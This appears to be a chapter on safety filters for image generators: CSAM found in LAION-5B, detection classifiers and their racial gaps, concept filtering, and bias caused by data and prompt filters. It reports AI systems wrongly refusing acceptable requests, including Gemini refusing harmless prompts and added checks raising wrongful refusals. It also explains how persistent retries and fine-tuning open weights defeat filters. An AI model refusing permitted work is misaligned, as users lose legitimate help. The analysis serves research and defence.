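The filter blocked almost every unsafe video about self-harm, but it also wrongly blocked acceptable videos most often in that category. A low threshold would be expected to have both effects, and OpenAI may have considered the tradeoff reasonable. The acceptable videos came from testers who were probing the limits of the rules, so the filter probably made this mistake less often on everyday requests.

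Adding another check can reduce unsafe outputs but increase wrongful refusals. When OpenAI tested its earlier GPT-4o image generator with only prompt and output filters, the system produced something unsafe in 4.5% of the relevant tests and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the unsafe share fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. At these rates, for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable requests, the extra check would prevent 16 unsafe results and wrongly refuse 85 more requests.

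The moderation services involve the same trade-off between missing sexual images and wrongly flagging others. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,300 images without sexual content but missed 70% of those with it. Rekognition missed 29% of the sexual images but wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. The developer of a children's drawing app might prefer Rekognition, while the developer of a tool for medical illustrators might prefer OpenAI's service. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged about a quarter of the non-sexual images and still missed 80% of the sexual ones, so it would suit neither developer.

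Some harms are serious enough to justify a dedicated detector with its own threshold. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. For most other categories, a company has to decide how many wrongful refusals it will accept, and outsiders can judge that decision only if it publishes its rates of wrongful refusals and of missed unsafe content. OpenAI didn't publish a wrongful refusal rate for Images 2.5. But the system blocked 21.9% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 23.1% for its predecessor, so its lower rate of unsafe pictures probably didn't come from refusing more.

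## Child sexual abuse material in datasets and outputs

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, and each viewing harms the children in it again. To build and check a filter for other material, such as violence, a company can collect examples, pay people to label them, look at those near the filter's threshold and generate more with its own model. With CSAM, any of these steps could be a crime, so developers depend on a few specialist organisations, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

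### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B was a public dataset of about 5.8 billion image links and captions, and parts of it were used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered it for illegal content before releasing it. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report from the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that many hundreds of known abuse images had got through the filter.

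LAION had published an estimate of how likely each entry's image was to be unsafe. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Thiel sent the links that LAION had rated unsafe to PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing service that compares pictures with known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then validated the matches. Thiel also used exact fingerprints, classifiers and a search for images similar to the matches, which produced new candidates for outside parties to verify.

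404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008, or about 1 in 5.8 million entries in the full dataset. The Register's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image Generators* (2023) reported that the search covered more than 32 million entries and that the total was probably a significant undercount. That seems likely, because the search began with entries that LAION's classifier had rated unsafe, and nobody could check images whose links had died.

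LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, and that an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner. But LAION had already received at least one warning. In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and a LAION engineer replied the following March that the link was dead.

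The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. In early 2023, LAION had calculated a fingerprint for every image to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind its links. To clean the dataset, it compared those fingerprints and the links with 16.2 million hashes from the British and Canadian organisations and a shorter list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, without opening any of them.

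LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset had many thousands of such links. It estimates that more than 1,200 of the matched links were already dead, so the number that still led to abuse images was probably lower. But the figure covers only exact copies of files these organisations already knew about, so it leaves out resized copies and unreported images. LAION's own results suggest that these omissions matter, because Thiel's 3,114 hashes, which came from searching LAION-5B itself, produced 1,714 matches, while the Canadian list of 14 million produced 1,129.

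LAION could not publish the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images so that others could delete them, because anyone could have followed the links. It therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries that both an image classifier and a word list had marked as suspicious. People with an old copy of the dataset can compare it with Re-LAION and delete whatever Re-LAION no longer contains, without learning which few entries matched a hash.

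### Why the cleaned dataset did not repair the models

Removing links from LAION-5B did not change models already trained on the images. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford wanted people to delete or clean any datasets they had built from LAION-5B, and websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, particularly where it had no safeguards.

That version stayed online for another eight months. Runway ML, which had been distributing it, took it down in the same week that LAION released the cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. Withdrawing a model makes it harder to find but does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

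It is unclear how much the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed to models' ability to produce such imagery. Marshall Independent's *Study shows AI image-generators being trained on explicit photos of children* (2023) reported that, until Thiel's study, researchers had thought models did this only by combining what they had learned from two separate kinds of picture. The newspaper said that the images in the dataset had made it easier. That is plausible, but Thiel's study searched a dataset and did not compare models trained with and without the images. The models could have gained some of this ability from combining the two kinds of picture anyway. Developers must remove every abuse image regardless of its effect on the model, because keeping it is illegal and harms the child.

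### Known files and new files

Hash matching works well for child sexual abuse material because specialist organisations have spent years collecting and verifying hashes. A match is strong evidence that a file is illegal, and nobody has to view it again. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends hash lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation. NCMEC offers a separate list for AI-generated material.

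Hash matching finds only known files, so it misses new abuse photographs and is of little use on a generator's outputs, which are normally new pictures. Companies therefore add a classifier. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using both methods on uploads. The hashes come from OpenAI's own child safety team and from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit that also built the classifier. When OpenAI confirms abuse material in its training data, it removes the material and reports it to the authorities.

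A classifier's result is less certain than a hash match, so someone has to review what it flags. Companies that provide these classifiers often require their customers to have reviewers and a way to report to NCMEC, which many small companies lack. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of others report little or nothing. ROOST makes free safety software, including Coop, which companies can use for this review and reporting. It notes that better tools could increase the number of reports even if the amount of abuse material stayed the same.

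### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier to detect new abuse images, free to organisations it has vetted. NCMEC helped to design, train and evaluate the classifier. Its help gave OpenAI access to controlled data from past cases, which OpenAI could not have collected itself.

OpenAI's classifier has one signal for suspected abuse material and another for whether that material may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that no other widely available classifier has the second signal. The distinction could help investigators decide what to look at first, since a photograph may show a child who is still in danger. But a child may also have been harmed when material is labelled AI-generated, because a generated picture can use a real child's likeness.

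In an evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive. Reviewers would have fewer images to check, and fewer innocent users would come under suspicion. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

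Three companies tried the classifier before its release:

| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations |

These results measure different things. The figure from fal is the precision of the classifier's most confident flags, while SafetyKit's is recall for one kind of image. A company may decide against a ban even when a flag is correct, so invideo AI's figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the flags were wrong.

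OpenAI also added a warning to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. It explains the consequences and points them to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated attempts can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

### The model card and the gap by race

Along with the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card that describes how the classifier was built, how well it performs and where it is weak. ROOST calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers of this kind and found little published evidence about their performance, so companies have had little to compare OpenAI's classifier with.

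The card breaks the results down by age, race and sex. The main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real cases, this check is at least twice as likely to miss abuse images of Black children as those of children from other groups. The classifier also did worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

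Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap and say that it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They argue that other classifiers probably have similar biases, since researchers have found them in text moderation and image filters, but outsiders cannot check because the other developers publish no model cards. They favor publishing because a company that knows where a classifier is weak can adjust its threshold or send more images to human reviewers.

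The cause of the gap is unknown. The training data may have included too few images of Black children, or the classifier may handle darker skin or poor lighting badly. The racial tags add some uncertainty because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. But a gap of 23 to 29 percentage points is too large to dismiss as a labelling problem without evidence.

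The praise for OpenAI is not entirely independent, because ROOST was a partner in the launch and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST. Both pieces still draw attention to the classifier's weaknesses, and much of the article by Rodriguez and colleagues is about the racial gap. ROOST also says that OpenAI, in its card, calls for shared, independent tests of all such classifiers. ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on how accurate these classifiers are.

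### Keeping images of children apart from sexual content

Even if a dataset contains no abuse images, a generator trained on it may be able to produce them by combining what it learned about children with what it learned from adult sexual content. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend that developers remove images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

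A developer can separate adult content from images of children in training data by removing either one. Stability AI filtered out adult content for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which let it keep ordinary family photographs. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children instead. They reasoned that "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". A third option is to remove images of all people. OpenAI once trained a generator this way, and researchers could not get it to draw people, but few users would want such a model.

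Creţu and colleagues first tested more than 20 automated ways to find children in a dataset, using 9,937 labelled pictures of people, 1,675 of which showed a child. The table gives the method with the highest recall for each type of input.

| What the detector checked | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
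| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The combined method used a vision-language model and a long list of words for children. It matched these words even inside other words, so a caption containing "celebration" counted as a match for "brat". On a dataset of 2.3 million images, the method removed 27.2%, although only about 7% showed a child. By the team's figures, roughly three-quarters of the removed images had no child in them, and about 9,800 images of children remained. In a collection of two billion images with the same share of children, more than eight million images of children would remain.

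The team then trained image generators from scratch, with and without the filter. It could not legally or ethically test them on abuse material, so it used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The stand-in also combines two subjects that a model can learn separately, and glasses can change how recognisable a person is. Human raters judged whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

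Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but people who kept trying could still get it without much extra effort. To measure this, the team used the chance of success in repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A persistent user can offset a filter that makes success ten times rarer by trying about ten times as often. This is a modest obstacle if nobody is monitoring requests, but a much larger one if a company checks each request and closes the account after the first few attempts. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, so their results don't show how well it works alongside the prompt filters, output filters and account checks of a hosted service.

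The team concluded that the filter offered no protection for models whose weights are public, because people can train such a model further and restore what the filter removed. Even a perfect filter would not solve this. To simulate one, the team chose a cartoon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and so was absent from its training data. The model could not draw the character from a prompt, but it could after further training on pictures of it.

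Filtering appeared more effective in the study by Sundara Rajan and colleagues, whose filtered generator almost never produced unwanted subjects, including children, on direct request. That result is an average over all the removed categories and reflects single requests, while Creţu and colleagues studied people determined to succeed. A filter can make accidental or casual misuse rare and still fail against someone persistent.

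The filter also affected harmless pictures. On one of the two datasets, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures included children. On both datasets, it drew older-looking women when asked for a "mother". A more precise filter fixed some of these problems but caused others.

The experiment provides less evidence about removing adult sexual content instead. A company that already forbids sexual images may give up less by doing this, and in experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering had its most consistent effect on nudity. But someone with the weights could also train that ability back in. Separating the two kinds of content is still a sensible precaution for a hosted model, where the company controls further training and has other checks.

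### Testing without illegal images

Companies normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI said in 2025 that US law forbids red-teaming AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. A tester who succeeded would have created an illegal image. OpenAI supported a New York bill that would give clear legal protection to responsible work on detecting and reporting such material. In November 2025, the British government proposed changing the law to let authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce CSAM.

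Without such permission, a developer can test a detector through a body such as NCMEC, which can provide controlled access to real cases, as it did for OpenAI's classifier. A generator is harder to test because the test itself may create an illegal image. The developer can use a stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did, or check separately whether the model can draw children and whether it can produce adult sexual content. A model that cannot do one of these is less likely to be able to combine them, but if it can do both, the check doesn't show how easily it would combine them.

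Stand-ins can overstate or understate a model's ability to produce abuse material. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as their stand-in, and they acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and so might be harder for a model to produce. Their stand-in also required a visible face and did not test body poses, so it could miss other relevant abilities. They could not check how closely it corresponds to abuse material, because that would have meant generating illegal images.

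## How filtering changes who appears in the data

Bias is an imbalance in how often groups of people appear in a collection, or in the roles they appear in. A filter can create such an imbalance by removing more pictures of some groups than of others.

Whether a dataset counts as biased depends on what it is compared with. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) counts any departure from an even split between men and women as bias. OpenAI compared its filtered data with the same data before filtering. Other researchers compare generated pictures with real-world statistics. If a quarter of a country's engineers are women, a dataset with the same share matches the real world but is biased by the even-split standard.

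The mix of people in a model's pictures can be unbalanced for several reasons. The web data may be unbalanced before anyone filters it. The filter may change the balance, which is called filter-induced bias. The model may also exaggerate the imbalance in its training data. Developers need to know which of these happened, because a better filter won't fix an imbalance that was already in the web data.

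### Imbalances in web data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find and label the people in that dataset. Of nearly 200 million people, the software labelled 42% as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share it labelled as Black, the next largest group. It could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the people.

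The team then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. People labelled as Middle Eastern appeared in these images about three times as often as in the whole dataset, and Black people 51% more often, while white people appeared 22% less often. Even if each caption is an accurate news report that no toxicity filter should remove, a model that learns from all of them may associate some groups with crime.

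Software assigned the labels based on people's appearance, so they may not match how people identify. Two human annotators agreed with each other on race and ethnicity only slightly more often than they agreed with the software. LAION-400M's builders had also already used CLIP to discard poorly matched image-text pairs, so the dataset is not a raw sample of the web.

### The case of DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI found that removing violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data had increased bias in the model's output. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, while one trained on the filtered data produced images of almost only men.

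OpenAI measured the effect across the whole dataset by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters judged only the images, but the captions gave a rough idea of what was removed. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have gone from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. That shift is too small to explain why female chief executives almost vanished. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of the pictures of women in business, or the model may have amplified the change.

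OpenAI suggested two causes for the uneven removal. Even if women and men appear equally often on the web, pictures of women may be sexualised more often, so even an error-free filter for sexual content would remove more of them. The classifier may also be biased because of how OpenAI built it or defined its categories. For example, it might flag a woman in swimwear but not a man. A more accurate classifier would make fewer such errors, but it would still remove more women if more of the sexual images showed women.

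OpenAI didn't measure how much each cause contributed. False alarms probably contributed a lot, because most of the removed images didn't break any rules and loosening the filters for DALL·E 3 made the removal less uneven.

### Correcting the balance with weights

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI kept the filters and gave the remaining images different weights in training. An image with a weight of 2 affects the model roughly as much as two copies of it would.

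Let U(x) be how common images like x are in the unfiltered dataset, and F(x) how common they are in the filtered one. The weight that restores the original balance is

weight(x) = U(x) / F(x)

because multiplying F(x) by this weight gives U(x). Nobody can count every kind of image among hundreds of millions, so OpenAI estimated the ratio with a classifier. It sampled images from both datasets and trained the classifier to predict which dataset each one came from. If the samples are of equal size, the correct probabilities are

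P(unfiltered|x) = U(x) / (U(x) + F(x))

P(filtered|x) = F(x) / (U(x) + F(x))

Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

P(unfiltered|x) / P(filtered|x) = U(x) / F(x)

The classifier's two probabilities are therefore enough to calculate the weight. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

For OpenAI's example of cats and dogs, starting with 200 photographs of each, the calculation is as follows.

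| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs before filtering | 200 | 200 |
| Photographs after filtering | 100 | 50 |
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of "unfiltered" | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Probability of "filtered" | 4/7 | 2/5 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Photographs × weight | 75 | 75 |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

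OpenAI used a fairly weak classifier because a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule, which would make the method fail. In the example, each of the 150 remaining photographs makes up 1/400 of the unfiltered set and 1/150 of the filtered set, so a classifier that treated every photograph separately would give them all the same weight, 0.375. Two-thirds of the weighted set would still be cats. The classifier has to recognise broad categories, such as dogs, without predicting what the filter did with each picture.

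The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples found earlier. But the unfiltered model also drew more men than women as chief executives, so even a perfect correction would have left that imbalance.

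Reweighting cannot restore a group that the filter removed entirely, because no images of it are left. In the formula, F(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Reweighting also works poorly for groups that the filter almost removes. If only 10 of the 200 dogs remained alongside 100 cats, each dog would need ten times the weight of a cat, and the model would have to learn what dogs look like from ten photographs. Those ten might also be atypical, since they passed a filter that removed nearly all the others.

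### Quality filters

Filters unrelated to safety can remove far more data than safety filters. Many dataset builders use CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption and discard low-scoring pairs. CommonPool's toxicity filters removed 19% of the downloaded pairs, while the usual CLIP filter for CommonPool removes 70% of what remains.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined which people this filter excludes. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and calculated each group's pass rate (the share of its data that the filter kept). CommonPool doesn't record who appears in its images, so they estimated this by searching captions for words that name groups, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim", and by using Amazon Rekognition to estimate the age and gender of people in about 11,000 images with a single face. They used languages and web addresses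 as clues to where data came from.

Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ people passed filtering much less often than those that mentioned other groups. Images of women also passed less often than images of men. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. A second method, which estimated gender by comparing faces with a database of people who had stated their gender, gave pass rates of about 25% for women and 28% for men.

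Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often. Above age 20, men were more common and passed more often, and older women had especially low pass rates. The team calls this exclusion amplification because the filter removes a larger share of groups that are already less common.

The pattern was different for race. About two-thirds of the faces were in the white group, but images of Black and Latino people passed the filter more often than images of white people. Images of Asian people passed least often. A group's size in the data therefore does not reliably predict how often its images will pass.

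Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample and had a pass rate of 48%, compared with 30% for all pairs, so their share would rise to roughly 57% after filtering. This is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions. But websites from non-Western countries also tended to have lower pass rates, and some of this difference remained among English captions alone.

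The filter also changed which words appeared with each gender. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men, while those containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they mentioned women. Even a dataset with equal numbers of men and women could therefore become more stereotyped.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tools for estimating gender and race make mistakes, and that different pass rates don't prove that CLIP treats groups differently. Some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions. Captions with the word "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, even though images of women passed less often than images of men. The two measurements cover different data, since many pictures of women have captions that don't mention women. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data learns from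 fewer pictures of the groups whose images are excluded more often.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained the same CLIP-style model on three sets of five billion English image-text pairs: one selected by CLIP, one selected by another classifier, and one chosen at random. CLIP's selection gave the best results on standard tests, which mostly reflect Western content. Both filtered sets did worse than the random one on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising objects and landmarks from different parts of the world.

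These filters removed many harmless pictures but left some explicit material. Hong and colleagues checked the source websites of about 400,000 image-caption pairs from CommonPool that had passed the dataset's toxicity filters. They found 4,104 pairs from sites that an online service had labelled as pornographic, violent or similar, and 211 of these had sexually explicit captions. They estimate that the full dataset contains 6.3 to 7.2 million such captions. They did not inspect the images, so the number of explicit pictures is unknown. The CLIP filter then let through 11 of the 211 pairs, which is reasonable for a tool that only checks whether captions match their images.

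### Earlier evidence from text

Researchers had already found similar effects in text datasets. The builders of C4, a large collection of web text, used a list of forbidden words to remove offensive pages. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that the list was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalised groups. A support group for gay teenagers may use some of the same words as a pornographic site, so a word list can remove both. Another study found that the quality filter for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, favoured writing from larger schools and schools in wealthier and urban areas.

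Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, show that the problem extends beyond these two datasets. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods described in them. The filters reduced harmful text but also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. One reason may be that text about a group includes much of the abuse directed at it, so removing the abuse also removes text about the group. Filters also mistake some groups' ordinary language for harmful text more often than others', which adds to the loss.

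### What the model adds

Seshadri and colleagues investigated whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the imbalance in its training data. For 62 occupations, they measured

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so the imbalance grew by 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

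Most of this amplification came from a difference between captions and prompts. The test prompts never mentioned gender, but more than half of the captions did, particularly when someone's gender was unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. When the team compared prompts with similarly worded captions that left out gender, average amplification fell to 4.35 points.

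The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) nevertheless gives the engineer figures as an example of amplification. The explanation matters to developers who want to fix the problem, though it makes no difference to a user who asks for an engineer and almost always gets a man. A dataset could contain equal numbers of male and female engineers and still teach a model to draw men if the captions mention gender mainly for women.

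Settings that a developer chooses after training also affect how biased a model's images are. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and varied the number of steps it used to form each picture. The share that matched the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising with more steps even after the pictures had stopped improving. In small models trained on data with a known imbalance, the images were more imbalanced than the data when the model was set to follow the request strongly, and less imbalanced when it was set to follow the request weakly.

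A developer can therefore reduce bias somewhat without retraining. But even the best setting left about 95% of the lawyers matching the stereotype.

### Does balanced data produce balanced pictures?

Balancing the data probably helps, but the evidence suggests that it wouldn't remove all of the bias in models. Girrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in images whose captions contained a given word, such as "sailor", with models' gender bias for that word. The imbalance in the data predicted about 60% to 70% of the variation in bias between words, both in CLIP and in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Changing the data would therefore probably change the models, but the team didn't retrain any to check. Its results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

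Discarding some of a dataset's more common images can balance it, and doesn't necessarily make the generated pictures worse. Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, grouped similar training images into clusters and kept an equal number from each. They found that balanced data mattered more for performance than more data. But they clustered images by general similarity rather than gender, so the finding doesn't show whether this method would balance the genders in pictures of chief executives.

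More data alone does not reduce gender bias. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on one, ten and a hundred billion image-text pairs. The largest model matched random pictures with the label "Male" rather than "Female" about 87% of the time when trained on one billion pairs, 85% on ten billion and 87% on a hundred billion.

Deliberate rebalancing worked better for languages. Seven rare languages, including Telugu and Maori, together made up about 0.8% of the data, and the team raised each of them to 1%. The model improved on these languages and became only slightly worse on common ones. Maori's share rose a thousandfold, from 0.001%. Such an increase can involve repeating the same data many times, and it works only if some data in the language remains after filtering.

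*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests balancing data from the start and filtering subgroups to different degrees. For a quality filter, a developer could keep the best 30% of captions in each language instead of the best 30% overall. Using different thresholds is riskier for a toxicity filter, because a looser threshold for pictures of women would keep more sexual pictures as well as more harmless ones.

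### Correcting the pictures instead

Companies that cannot change a model's data or weights can still try to correct its output. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives this as a reason for developing methods that need no retraining. An ordinary output filter cannot correct stereotypes, because moderation services that look at individual pictures recognise them no better than chance, and blocking a picture of a male engineer would not make the next picture show a woman.

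One alternative is to change the prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Fair Diffusion that randomly adds gendered words to prompts. If a user asks for a firefighter, the system might add "woman" to the prompt half the time and "man" the other half. This can balance the pictures even if the training data is unbalanced, as long as the generator has learned to draw both. However, it balances only the characteristics that someone has thought to include, and the generator may still show female firefighters in more stereotyped ways.

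*Debias Anything* (2026) points out that promoting diversity alone doesn't ensure fair representation. A set of images of chief executives could vary in age, clothing and background and still show only men. The paper proposes guiding the generator towards both variety and balance, without labelled examples of each group.

A correction of this kind also has to detect when a request leaves a characteristic open. Google's Gemini chatbot failed to do this in February 2024 when, according to DailyAI's *Google pulls Gemini’s image generator feature after controversial results* (2024), it produced racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after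 the feature's launch.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Raghavan did not say whether the system produced this range by adding words to users' prompts.

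The feature had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce an image that matches it. When a user specifies a person's race, the system has no reason to vary it. Refusing such a request keeps a group out of the generated images, just as a training-data filter can remove it from the dataset.

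## Whose content the filters misjudge

A filter can treat groups unequally even if it leaves their shares of a dataset unchanged. Unequal errors are differences between groups in how often a filter wrongly flags or wrongly misses their content. Two gaps measure them:

recall gap = recall for group A − recall for group B

false positive gap = false positive rate for group A − false positive rate for group B

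A filter with a higher false positive rate for one group removes a larger share of that group's harmless content. Lower recall leaves a group less protected if the harm falls on its members, as with the Black children whose abuse images OpenAI's classifier missed more often. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) calls the first group "silenced" and the second "unprotected", though the same group can be both.

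Suppose two groups each have 1,000 items, including 100 harmful ones. A filter removes 90 harmful and 45 harmless items from the first group, and 45 harmful and 90 harmless items from the second. Both groups lose 135 items, so the balance between them stays the same. But the second group loses twice as much harmless content and is left with 55 harmful items instead of 10. Conversely, even an error-free filter can change the balance.

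### The same request in six kinds of English

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether prompt filters treat a request differently depending on its dialect. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and used GPT-5.4 to translate each one into five other dialects, for a total of 27,696 prompts. All six versions of a prompt describe the same picture, so a fair filter should treat them alike.

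The team tested three filters on the text: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's embedding with those of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API. Each cell of the table gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6%, 15.6% | 37.3%, 3.8% | 30.0%, 0.2% |
| African American | 88.1%, 32.4% | 52.4%, 8.1% | 26.9%, 0.1% |
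| Chicano | 76.1%, 43.8% | 45.2%, 2.8% | 28.2%, 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1%, 21.3% | 41.9%, 8.6% | 28.5%, 0.3% |
| Indian | 69.4%, 15.7% | 34.6%, 1.3% | 29.8%, 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 73.2%, 8.0% | 41.7%, 6.5% | 25.4%, 0.2% |

NSFW-T's false positive rate was 15.58% for standard English, 32.37% for African American English and 43.75% for Chicano English. It gave a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard a score of 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. But it had a lower false positive rate and slightly higher recall for Jamaican English than for standard English.

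LatentGuard caught a larger share of harmful prompts in four of the five dialects than in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so the difference is unequal treatment but not an error. OpenAI's service missed more harmful prompts in dialect, by up to 4.6 percentage points, a small increase compared with the 70% it already missed in standard English.

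To check whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general, the team added random typos to the standard prompts until CLIP's text encoder placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. Typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so its false alarms seem to come from dialect. The evidence for the other two filters is weaker. In the comparison with Jamaican English, typos alone lowered the recall of OpenAI's service by 2.8 points, more than half of the drop seen with the dialect. They also raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, as much as most dialects did.

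Kim and colleagues then ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any filter. Two image classifiers scored the pictures from dialect and standard prompts nearly the same, so the image generator was not the main source of the problem. PromptGuard, a safeguard that attaches a learned safety signal to the prompt, did add to the problem. It pulled about 20% of pictures away from what harmless standard prompts had asked for, and 40% to 50% for harmless prompts in the other dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture as it forms, did this to about 1% or less in every dialect. The measure is rough, because a drop in picture quality can also make a picture match its prompt less well.

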